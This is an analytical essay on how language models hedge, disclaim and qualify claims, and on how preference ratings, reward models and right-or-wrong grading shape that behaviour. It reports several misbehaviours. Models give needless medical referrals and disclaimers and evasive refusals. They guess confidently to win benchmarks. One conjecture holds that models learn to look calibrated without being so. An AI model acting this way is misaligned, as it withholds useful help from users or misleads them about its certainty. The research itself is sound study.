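Testing whether hedges warn readers of errors requires comparing them with an answer key, as Sadi and colleagues did in 2026 with five open models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one missing a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The instructions asked for accurate, concise answers and didn't mention uncertainty, so the models chose when to hedge.

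The models attempted 1,169 answers. The reported percentages imply these counts:

| Wording | Wrong | Correct | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged ("I think", "might") | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

The hedges do carry some information, since hedged answers were wrong more often. But only a quarter of the wrong answers were hedged, and the AUROC was 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected if hedges carried no information. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) calls a wrong answer with no sign of doubt a silent failure. There were 390 silent failures, more than five times the 72 correct answers that were hedged. Hedged answers were wrong two times out of three, so even they often sounded too confident, because a reader who sees "I think" would hardly expect that error rate.

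The problem was clearest with the incomplete questions. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time and guessed the rest of the time. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the share of wrong answers with a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of correct answers with a hedge doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%. The models stated their assumptions or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 of 471 attempts.

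Some features of the study inflate these failure rates. Answers with "likely" or "generally" counted as unhedged, so some of the silent failures contained a weak warning. The request for concise answers could have discouraged hedges, and 14 questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw. The raters disagreed a lot about what counted as a hedge until they reread the definitions and scored the answers again. The study included no closed commercial models, which might hedge differently.

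In a logic test, the prompt determines whether a hedge is warranted, which avoids disputes about how doubtful a fact is. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 150 prompts whose information allowed only one conclusion and 300 that left several open. The model stated the conclusion without hedging in all 150 of the first group, but in 33 of the second (11%) it asserted one possibility as fact when only "may" was justified.

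### Whether "probably" differs from "possibly"

A model's hedges could be informative even if it used them in its own way. If it always said "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, readers could learn what its "perhaps" meant. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this kind of consistency. Liu and Cohan told the models to hedge when uncertain, measured their confidence from repeated answers, and calculated the average confidence for each phrase.

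On new questions from the same dataset, these averages were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On other datasets, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. With an error that large, a phrase that corresponds to 80% confidence on one topic could correspond to 54% on another.

The order of the phrases from least to most confident was more stable across datasets, but much of that stability came from treating "no hedge" as one of the phrases. Without it, the correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers can therefore learn something from whether these models hedge, but much less from which hedge they use.

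### Limits of scope and balance

Leaving out the limits of a true claim can make it false. If a drug worked in a trial of adults over 60, "the drug works" is a broader claim than the trial supports. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B made broader claims than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Most of the models overgeneralized even when prompted to be accurate.

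There is less evidence about when a balanced answer is warranted. Sadi and colleagues also asked their five models 100 opinion questions, and raters judged 67.8% of the answers to the complete versions of the questions to be balanced. We can't tell from that figure how many of those answers should have been balanced, because some opinion questions have a well-supported answer. To find out, researchers would have to sort the questions by how much informed people disagree about them.

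### Safety disclaimers

Medical answers have the highest rates of hedging. In July 2025, *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 on 227 real patients' questions. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional. Yet a doctor and a psychologist had rated 34% of the questions as low urgency, meaning that online advice was enough to start with. Even if all the answers without a referral were to low-urgency questions, about 90% of the answers to those questions still included a referral.

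Some of these referrals were warranted. With advice like "See a doctor if the pain gets worse", a patient knows when self-care is no longer enough. But the referrals that GPT-4o, Claude and Grok gave low-urgency patients were mostly unconditional.

Patients can learn very little from "see a doctor", but advice to seek help urgently, such as "go to the emergency department", was much more informative. Only 15 of the 213 answers with such urgent advice (7%) concerned low-urgency questions. GPT-4o assigned these ratings, including those for its own answers, and its agreement with two doctors on a sample ranged from moderate to substantial.

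Disclaimers also varied little with the user's claimed expertise. Sadi and colleagues asked 50 harmless safety questions, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia. A caveat appeared in 90.8% of answers when the user gave no identity and in 94.4% when the user claimed to be a physician. Ignoring the claim is practical because a model can't verify it, but real physicians then get warnings they don't need.

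A medical hedge is more useful when it names the source of the doubt. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives a generic "please consult a doctor" 2 points out of 5. An answer that explains what can't be ruled out without a chest X-ray gets 3. To get 5, an answer must separate established, probable, possible and unresolved conclusions. Where relevant, it must also suggest a next step or explain why the doubt can't be resolved yet.

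Judging whether an answer handled doubt well is hardest when information is missing. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, uses a language model to grade chatbots' health answers against criteria that physicians wrote. Physicians also judged some of the answers to check the model's grades. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high when more information could have reduced the uncertainty. Uncertainty that no further information could remove made no difference (odds ratio 1.01).

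### Remarks about being an AI

*Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* studies how models interpret hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy. GPT-4o included a disclaimer, such as "As an AI, I cannot provide a medical diagnosis", in 96.9% of its answers, Gemini in 76.8% and Claude in 60.0%. Such a disclaimer can remind readers of a general limitation, but when it appears in nearly every answer, it can't help them identify the unreliable ones.

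In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) checked whether disclaimers accompany riskier answers. They entered each of ten invented descriptions of eye problems into both models five times and judged which answers could cause harm. For DeepSeek R1, disclaimers and potential harm were almost unrelated. For example, it included a disclaimer in all five answers about a corneal erosion, which were all potentially harmful, and in all five about dry eye, none of which were.

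ChatGPT-4o showed a weak tendency to put disclaimers on its safer answers. All five of its answers about the corneal erosion were potentially harmful and none had a disclaimer, while most of its harmless answers about a stye had one. Ten cases are too few to establish this pattern, but they give no evidence that disclaimers are more common on harmful answers.

Whether a model adds a disclaimer can depend more on the format of the question than on the model's limitations. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions about low back pain, compared with 28% of answers to questions that included images. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert each included one in at least 84% of their text answers and none of their image answers. There were only five image questions per model,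 so the exact rates are uncertain. These models can't examine a patient in either format, so that limitation doesn't explain why the disclaimers disappeared.

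## How training rewards hedging and how it punishes it

Raters mark down answers that express doubt about a fact, and reward models penalize them more heavily. Yet the chat models that Reis and colleagues tested told patients to see a professional in 97% of their answers. Assistants can be both overconfident and overcautious because different kinds of rating affect different kinds of hedging. Raters comparing two answers to a trivia question have little reason to choose the one that begins "I'm not sure", but when they judge whether an answer about drug doses is harmful, they have little reason to prefer one without a warning.

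### How raters treat "I'm not sure"

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) traced the overconfidence of chat models from 2023 back through their training. They searched four public collections of preference data for weakeners, such as "perhaps it's", and strengtheners, such as "I'm certain it's". Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text, which had neither, 9% more often than text with a strengthener, and chose text with a weakener 9% less often than plain text.

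The gap for weakeners is small, with an odds ratio of about 0.885. But under the formula for the optimum of preference training, with β at 0.1, a gap of that size would cut a hedge from 5% of answers to 1.5%. The gap isn't adjusted for length, and since longer answers tend to win, an adjustment would probably widen it.

The figures also pool different kinds of judgement. One of the four collections is Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. If the harmlessness raters favoured caution, the pooled figures understate how much the other raters disliked it.

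### How reward models treat it

Zhou and colleagues then tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on these collections. They had it score replies to questions like "What is the capital of Palau?", using 30 phrases that chat models often produce. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with a strengthener 0.82 and replies with a weakener −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and weakened replies corresponds to odds of about 360 to 1 in favor of the plain reply, while the raters' odds were close to even. Part of that difference comes from the test, because a one-line reply about a capital has little to score except its wording.

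The chat models' wording changed in the same direction. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base and SFT models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the model trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than weakeners. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal from base to chat versions.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, had reward models score two copies of the same answer to rule out differences in content. One copy ended with a high confidence score (a random number from 7 to 10) and the other with a low one (0 to 3). ArmoRM, which also appears in Peng and colleagues' tests, consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. A Tülu 2 model trained with DPO showed the same bias when the researchers used its probabilities as rewards.

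Leng and colleagues also ran a causal test. They retrained a reward model to score high confidence above low confidence for chosen answers, and the reverse for rejected ones. They trained chat models against the original and retrained versions, using the same prompts. Those trained against the retrained version had a lower calibration error. This ties overconfidence to the reward model more firmly than a comparison of existing models can. The test measured only the numerical confidence scores that a model gives on request, so it doesn't show whether the same training would change how often a model says "probably".

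Reward models from 2025 and 2026 have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* sets out how a reward model that knows the answers to a set of questions should rank four replies, from best to worst:

1. correct and direct
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to knowledge, reasoning and maths questions. They tested five reward models, an older one from OpenAssistant and four newer ones, most of them close to the best available. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge, the reverse of the intended order. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

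The researchers then calculated the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for hedged and direct answers, and removed that component from the model's calculations. Each model still preferred the direct version on questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, but now preferred the hedged version where it had ranked them wrongly. All five reward models therefore contained some information about which answers were doubtful, but a general penalty on hedges had been masking it.

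Raters who can't check the facts have a sensible reason to mark down a hedged answer. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged an AI partner's contributions turn by turn. When the researchers added hedges to every incorrect turn and no others, people's estimates of how likely those turns were to be correct fell by 17 points. That is the right response to a well-placed hedge, but a rater who has learned it will also mark down a correct answer with a needless "I'm not sure" and prefer a wrong answer that sounds settled.

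A chat model doesn't always learn its reward model's bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small Llama chat model against one of the five reward models with the bias. Ordinary training didn't change the chat model's stated confidence. Confidence rose only when training also subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens of length, and the model's accuracy on open trivia questions fell at the same time. Under the smaller penalty, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.4 points, so the penalty itself also favors dropping hedges. The starting model had already been through preference training, so it may have had few hedges left for ordinary training to remove.

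### Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know"

Some training and most public benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model that is 10% sure of someone's birthday earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know".

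"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3, an open chat model, was asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. On tests that give no credit for "I don't know", a model that guesses like this will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits what it doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a passable answer that contains invented facts. Developers use such scores to compare models, so Kalai and colleagues expect models that admit uncertainty to keep scoring lower, even if researchers add a few special tests for invented facts. They base their argument on the proof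 and the survey of benchmarks, and didn't train a model under different grading rules to measure the effect.

This argument applies only to some hedges. Right-or-wrong grading punishes a model for withholding an answer or making it less specific, but it often neither rewards nor punishes a "probably" in front of a specific answer. If the correct answer is 30 September, a grader that looks only at the date gives full marks to "probably 30 September" and none to "sometime in autumn".

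Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is more than zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its formula gives 3.) Several university entrance exams in India subtract points for wrong answers too, as did older versions of the American SAT.

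### When a hedge earns more than a plain answer

The same kind of calculation shows when training will favour a hedge. Suppose that raters or graders score answers like this:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | −4 |
| Hedged answer | 0.8 | −1 |

These scores follow the ideal order in *One Bias After Another*. A hedge makes a correct answer slightly less useful and a wrong one much less harmful. With probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are

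$$\text{plain} = p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4 \qquad\qquad \text{hedged} = 0.8p - (1-p) = 1.8p - 1$$

The plain answer has the higher expected reward when 5*p* − 4 is greater than 1.8*p* − 1, or when *p* is above 0.9375. The model therefore does best by hedging any answer it is less than about 94% sure of.

If the model can also answer "I don't know" for 0 points, it should do so when its confidence is below 56%, hedge between 56% and 94%, and answer plainly above that.

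A model can follow this rule only if it can estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right. Suppose it faces 100 questions on one topic. It has learned the answers to 80 and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 right, so it will get 90 right on average. The table compares three ways of answering, leaving out abstention.

| Way of answering | Expected score |
|---|---|
| State all 100 answers plainly | 50 |
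| Hedge all 100 answers | 62 |
| State the 80 known answers plainly and hedge the other 20 | 78 |

A model that can't tell the two groups apart can go only by its overall accuracy on this topic, which is 90%. Because that is below the 94% threshold, it scores highest by hedging every answer. This adds 80 unneeded hedges along with the 20 useful ones. Training could therefore produce unneeded hedges even if no rater likes hedges for their own sake. If the model could tell the groups apart, its score would rise by 16 points and it would stop hedging the 80 answers that don't need it.

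The threshold depends on only two numbers. Let *g* be the number of points that a hedge saves when the answer is wrong, and *h* the number it costs when the answer is right. In the example, *g* is 3 and *h* is 0.2. As long as both are positive, the plain answer wins when

$$p > \frac{g}{g+h}$$

Different ways of scoring therefore lead to very different behaviour:

| Scoring | *g* | *h* | Best policy |
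|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalty for plain errors | 3 | 0.2 | Hedge below 94% |
| Mild penalty for plain errors | 0.3 | 0.2 | Hedge below 60% |
| No penalty for errors | 0 | 0.2 | Never hedge |
| Hedges lower the score of wrong answers too | −0.2 | 0.2 | Never hedge |
| Needless hedges cost nothing | 3 | 0 | Always hedge |

With no penalty for errors, every wrong answer earns 0. A plain answer has an expected score of *p* and a hedged one 0.8*p*, so even a model that is 5% sure does better without the hedge. The five reward models in *One Bias After Another* match the fourth row, since they gave hedged answers lower scores whether the answers were right or wrong. Training a model on their scores gives it no reason to hedge a factual claim, however doubtful.

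Developers who do punish errors face the opposite problem. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images, using a judge that compares the claims in different captions. A model could improve its score by hedging everything, so the developers added a penalty for excess hedging. Each caption is allowed a limited number of uncertain phrases, with a higher limit for longer captions. Each phrase over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases cut it by 39%. In the formula's terms, the penalty raises *h*. But it counts phrases without checking whether the doubt is justified, so a caption of a blurry photo could lose points for honest hedges.

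### Harmlessness ratings and evasive answers

The last row of the table, in which needless hedges are not penalized, is close to how early harmlessness ratings worked. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant Anthropic trained on two separate sets of comparisons. For one set, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. For the other, they wrote prompts likely to draw out something harmful, then judged the answers for harm.

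Judging harm separately from helpfulness favours evasive answers. Suppose someone asks how to get into a locked car. One reply says "I can't help with that." Another recommends a locksmith and explains how the locksmith would open the door. Most people who are locked out would want the second reply, but a rater who considers only harm may worry about thieves and choose the first, since the comparison doesn't penalise it for being useless.

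Anthropic came to see this evasiveness as a fault. Its follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), aimed to eliminate evasive responses and train an assistant that explains its objections to harmful requests. A language model compared responses for harmlessness by following written principles.

Harmlessness ratings can also encourage disclaimers. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes the instructions for an LLM judge that decides whether a response is harmful. One of the questions is "Does it provide sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care?" An accurate answer about drug doses could fail this test for lack of "modesty", and adding "please consult a doctor" is the easiest way to supply it.

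The threshold formula explains why such disclaimers would spread to low-risk questions. Here *p* is the chance that an answer is safe without a warning. A judge who considers only harm takes no points off for a needless warning, so *h* is 0, the threshold is 100%, and even a tiny risk makes a warning worth adding. If a separate helpfulness rating takes off a little for each needless warning, the threshold falls, but it stays high as long as *g* is much larger than *h*. For example, if an answer loses 10 points for missing a warning it needed (*g*) and 0.1 for including a needless one (*h*), the model should add a warning whenever *p* is below about 99%.

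The 97% referral rate fits this account, but it would also fit a direct instruction from developers to refer patients to a doctor. None of the reward-model tests above scored health answers with and without a referral. Researchers could easily make that comparison by taking answers to the low-urgency questions that Reis and colleagues used, adding or deleting "see a doctor", and checking whether a reward model's scores depend on the urgency.

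### Ratings for honesty

Some rating guides explicitly include expressed doubt as a criterion. *UltraFeedback* (2023), the collection rated by GPT-4, scores honesty separately from other aspects of an answer. Zamaraeva and colleagues quote its definition of honesty, which says that models should know what they do and don't know and "express uncertainty towards the given problem". Taken alone, the quoted phrase applies to any problem, including one the model can solve.

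The effect of an honesty rating depends on its scoring guide. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes one with a scale from 1 to 5. An entirely wrong answer gets 1 if it is confident and 2 if it is unconfident, while "I don't know" gets 3. A hedge therefore gains one point when the answer is entirely wrong. If it also loses one point when the answer is right, a model should hedge only claims that are more likely to be wrong than right. If a confident, correct answer gets 5, a confident answer also beats "I don't know" whenever the model is more than 50% sure. So even a guide written to reward honesty can favour a plain answer from a model that is 60% sure.

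The guide works only if the judge knows which answers are correct, because otherwise the judge can't tell a confident error from a confident fact. But the judge can always find the signs of uncertainty that the guide lists, such as "I guess", "probably" and refusals. A judge who relies on those signs will reward or punish hedges wherever they appear, depending on whether the answers seem correct.

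The judges for UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 also rated three aspects besides honesty, including helpfulness. If all four count equally, a hedge that gains one point for honesty and loses one for helpfulness leaves the overall score unchanged. Hedged answers therefore won't necessarily win, even if the definition of honesty includes expressing uncertainty.

### Cautious example answers

SFT can teach a model to hedge before any of its answers are rated. A person who writes "I think it was 1931" in an example answer is reporting their own doubt, but a model trained on that example picks up the wording whether or not it has learned the date well.

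Zhou and colleagues' comparison of training stages is consistent with this, since OpenAI's SFT model still used more weakeners than strengtheners. The base model did too, so the example answers left that balance in place, but the comparison can't show that they added hedges.

Disclaimers could spread more easily because they vary so little between answers. GPT-4o was one of the four models that referred nearly every patient to a professional, and it also supplied some of Tülu 3's SFT data. Almost all such health answers would include a referral, so a model trained on them would learn to add one regardless of urgency. To test this, researchers could compare the referral rate in the example answers with the model's rate before and after SFT.

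### Vague claims in confident wording

A model can also reduce its risk of error by saying less. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favour vague answers, which make many broad claims and support none with detail. In an example about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one says that it "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being".

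In one study, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions, most of them about language-processing research, to make them vaguer. It then made the vague versions specific again at roughly the same length, so that both versions had been rewritten. Four reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time on average, and their choices differed from those of the majority of human judges on more than half of the questions. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose vague answers far more often than people did.

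The human judgements are a weak point because the three people who made them also wrote the study and knew what it was testing. The rewriting instructions also called for an overview that "sounds comprehensive" and covers more aspects. The reward models' preference could therefore partly reflect breadth of coverage, which users sometimes want.

The study used different questions to test a separate habit, agreeing with the user. The LLM judges chose the more agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models were close to the human rate.

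Vague answers and hedged answers score well or badly for different reasons. "Exercise supports health" contains no "may" or "perhaps", so a reward model that penalises expressions of doubt would not mark it down. The claim is also almost impossible to prove wrong, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that this is why vague claims go unpenalised in the training data. "Exercise probably lowers the risk of diabetes" tells the reader more, but "probably" is the kind of word that reward models penalise. Training a chat model with a reward model biased against doubt and towards vagueness would favour answers that sound confident but claim very little.

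## Declining a stronger claim as both contrast and hedge

A research paper might call its explanation "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". The phrase is a contrast, with "a tested mechanism" as the rejected alternative. It is also a hedge, because the writer is telling readers to rely less on the explanation. Zamaraeva and colleagues call this a disavowal, in which the writer names a stronger version of their own claim and declines to make it.

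Disavowing a stronger claim is useful only if the disavowal passes the tests for both contrasts and hedges. Suppose a paper reports that people who nap remember more words, and adds that naps clear waste from the brain. Readers could mistake the second statement for a finding, so it helps to tell them it is a hypothesis. If the sentence already begins "We speculate that", the disavowal adds nothing. Even when readers need a warning, "We did not measure waste clearance" is more informative because it identifies the missing evidence.

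A writer who disavows a stronger claim, such as having a tested mechanism, gives up some credit, because most researchers would be glad to have one. This differs from disparaging a rival option, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts", which flatters the writer's own choice because nobody wants artifacts.

GPT-6 Sol rated how favourably each use of "rather than" presents its two alternatives, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average gap between the two ratings was 1.11 points for disavowals and 1.29 for other uses, and the gap was almost uncorrelated with whether the use was a disavowal (−0.07). In one sample, disavowals made up 16% of the uses in both Claude's papers and GPT-6 Sol's, but the gap was 0.81 for Claude and 1.86 for GPT-6 Sol.

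### How often "rather than" introduces a disavowal

Claude and GPT-6 Sol each labelled every use of "rather than", given the sentences around it, as a disavowal, a contrast between approaches, a contrast about what a finding is, or "other". A use counted as a disavowal only if both models chose that label. Of 947 uses, Claude labelled 147 as disavowals and GPT-6 Sol labelled 148, with 129 in common.

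| Source | Disavowals among uses of "rather than" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **First sample** | | |
| 2019 papers | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 2026 papers | 19 of 179 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 of 67 | 28.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 of 66 | 15.2% |
| **Second sample** | | |
| 2019 papers | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Claude, first drafts | 9 of 85 | 10.6% |
| Claude, revisions | 17 of 75 | 22.7% |
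| GPT-6 Sol, first drafts | 3 of 50 | 6.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol, revisions | 13 of 50 | 26.0% |

These are shares of the uses of "rather than", which has itself become more common. A 2026 paper contains the phrase eight times on average, including nearly one disavowal. GPT-5.6 Sol's papers contain it 15 to 19 times, including four or five disavowals. None of the 90 uses from 2019 was a disavowal. The true share for that year could still be as high as 4%, but the phrase was rare enough then that this would mean one disavowal in about 40 papers. Authors in 2019 surely declined stronger claims too, but in other words, which a search for "rather than" can't find.

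The shares also depend on the definition. One of the researchers coded 80 uses by hand, deliberately including some on which the two models disagreed, and found 36 disavowals, while the models agreed on 25. The researcher's count included rejections of too modest a description, such as "a general method rather than one calibration procedure", which enlarges the claim and so isn't a hedge.

The rise from first drafts to revisions is less certain than it looks in the table. A gap as large as Claude's would arise by chance about one time in 20. GPT-6 Sol's rate rose from 6% to 26%, but at least one of the two coders saw a disavowal in 24% of its first-draft uses, so part of the rise may come from the coders' disagreement about the drafts.

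### Why revision could add disavowals

Each model revised its draft after GPT-4o reviewed it. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that the models responded to criticism of overclaiming by qualifying their claims, but note that their data don't test this. The prompt also encouraged qualification, with an instruction to "adapt the claims and limitations honestly" where a reviewer's suggestion needed experiments that the model couldn't run.

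Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, tested which requests bring out this kind of caution. They gave 12 models 77 paragraphs, one at a time, from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. The main prompt asked for a revision that would hold up under peer review. Another model then counted the qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph, such as "these gains do not by themselves establish that ...". In such a sentence, as in a disavowal, the writer mentions a stronger claim and declines to make it, but may assert nothing in its place.

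In paragraphs that analyse results, the original authors and GPT-4o both wrote 0.04 of these qualifications per 100 words. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 0.08, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote almost 0.5, and GPT-6 Astra wrote 1.30. The OpenAI models showed a similar pattern for disavowals, with GPT-4o at the human level and its successors well above it.

When the prompt asked only for polishing, every model kept qualifications at the original authors' level. The models added the most when the prompt mentioned concerns a reviewer was likely to raise, and this was true even of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5. Asking for accuracy was evidently enough to produce qualifications without any mention of review. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-5.5 and Claude added as many as they did for peer review, and GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many.

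Some of this caution is justified. Two PhD students compared rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns with the full papers. Both judged 36 of 60 added qualifications redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. GPT-6 Astra's outright retractions were warranted more often. Of the 18 changes that both students called retractions, both considered 13 warranted and one unnecessary. The model was often right that a claim went too far, but it also qualified sound claims in ways a careful reader didn't need.

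### What an honesty instruction changes

The preference collection *UltraFeedback* happens to contain a randomised experiment on instructions. Its developers drew four models from a pool of 17 to answer each of about 64,000 prompts. Before each answer, they added a principle to the model's instructions, such as helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or stating a confidence level. They wrote one version of each principle by hand and had GPT-4 produce ten more.

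The set of principles varied by prompt source, but within each source, answers were assigned a principle at random. Zamaraeva and colleagues could therefore compare answers from the same source and model, adjust for length, and attribute the difference in wording to the principle. Before running the test, they recorded their prediction that honesty principles would make "rather than" more common.

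The table gives the odds ratio for each wording compared with the helpfulness instruction.

| Wording | Honesty | Truthfulness | Stating a confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not X but Y" | 1.34 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| "rather than" | 1.15 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| "instead of" | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| "not only/just/merely X but Y" | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The honesty instruction made models use the three plain contrasts more often and the emphatic one less often. The instruction to state a confidence level did not increase the use of any of them. Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that a general instruction to be honest shifts models from amplifying claims to correcting or disavowing them.

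The effects are small. If a wording appeared in 5% of answers under the helpfulness instruction, the honesty instruction would raise it to 5.7% for "rather than" and 6.6% for "not X but Y", and lower it to 3.5% for "not only X but Y". These differences are much smaller than the 20-fold gap in "rather than" between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-4o in papers written from 2019 abstracts. Part of the effect on "rather than" also isn't specific to honesty, since dividing 1.15 by the truthfulness figure of 1.08 leaves only 1.06.

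The largest effect may also include false matches. "I'm not certain, but I believe it was 1931" contains "not" followed by "but" without rejecting an alternative. An honesty instruction should produce many sentences like this. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) prints a version of that instruction for UltraFeedback, which tells the assistant to "express its uncertainty explicitly". When Zamaraeva and colleagues checked their search for "not X but Y" on research papers, an unrelated "but" was already a common source of error. Reading a few hundred of the matching UltraFeedback answers would show how much of the 1.34 comes from false matches.

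Nobody coded the UltraFeedback answers for disavowals. Honest answers could use "rather than" more often to correct users' mistakes, which is an ordinary factual contrast.

### Training for the appearance of calibration

Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that these contrasts are a side effect of post-training. Developers want models to be honest and calibrated, and a model can easily look calibrated by naming a stronger claim and declining to make it, without estimating how likely that claim is to be wrong. A rater who sees only one answer may mistake the disavowal for care and give it credit.

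The conjecture fits one of the earlier findings on hedges, that reward models penalise "I'm not sure" and "perhaps", because a disavowal contains neither. "This is a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism" confidently states the status of a claim, so a model rewarded for sounding both careful and sure could use it to do both. Researchers could test this by having reward models score the same claim with a disavowal, with "perhaps" and with no qualification.

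There is some evidence that LLM judges reward visible caution. Liao and colleagues had Grok 4.7 delete only the unsupported qualifications from 144 rewrites. Two other models then reviewed the shortened versions and scored them an average of 0.82 points lower on a 10-point scale (1 to 10). The drop was larger where Grok had deleted more words, so lost content may account for part of it. The reviewers' task, judging whether claims matched the evidence in a research paragraph, was also stricter than choosing between two chat answers.

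The honesty experiment is weaker support. Its 17 models date from 2023 or earlier, before "rather than" became much more common in the writing of OpenAI's models. The experiment also only instructed the models to be honest, which didn't change their parameters. Training a model on thousands of honesty ratings can affect its writing differently.

The confidence-level result does little to confirm the conjecture that models use contrasts to look calibrated. If the conjecture is right, an instruction about calibration might be expected to raise the use of contrasts, but it lowered "rather than" to 0.85. The conjecture can account for the drop, because an answer that says "80% confident" already looks cautious, so a contrast adds less. With that addition, however, the conjecture would have fit either result.

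Preference data give a more direct reason for doubt. In UltraFeedback and Tülu 3, the two datasets whose judges scored honesty, "not X but Y" lowers an answer's odds of being chosen. Tülu 3 8B, which was trained on such ratings, showed no lasting rise in its use of "rather than". Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore place the cause in the data and objectives of commercial models, which outsiders can't inspect. A cleaner test is possible with public data because UltraFeedback records its four scores separately. A team could train one model with the honesty scores and one without, then count the disavowals each writes.

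The rival explanation in Cybernetic Forests, training on checkable answers, also accounts for disavowals poorly, but for a different reason. A model solving a maths problem rejects wrong answers and replaces them, whereas a writer making a disavowal keeps the original claim and rejects an exaggeration of it, which does little to help solve the problem.

Neither account covers "not just X but Y", which makes a claim bigger and became rarer under the honesty instruction. The baseline probably contributes to that result, because the helpfulness instruction printed in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* calls for content that is "positive, interesting, engaging, educational, and helpful". The form was rarer under all three of the other instructions in the table than under the helpfulness instruction, as one would expect if the request for engaging content had made it more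 common.

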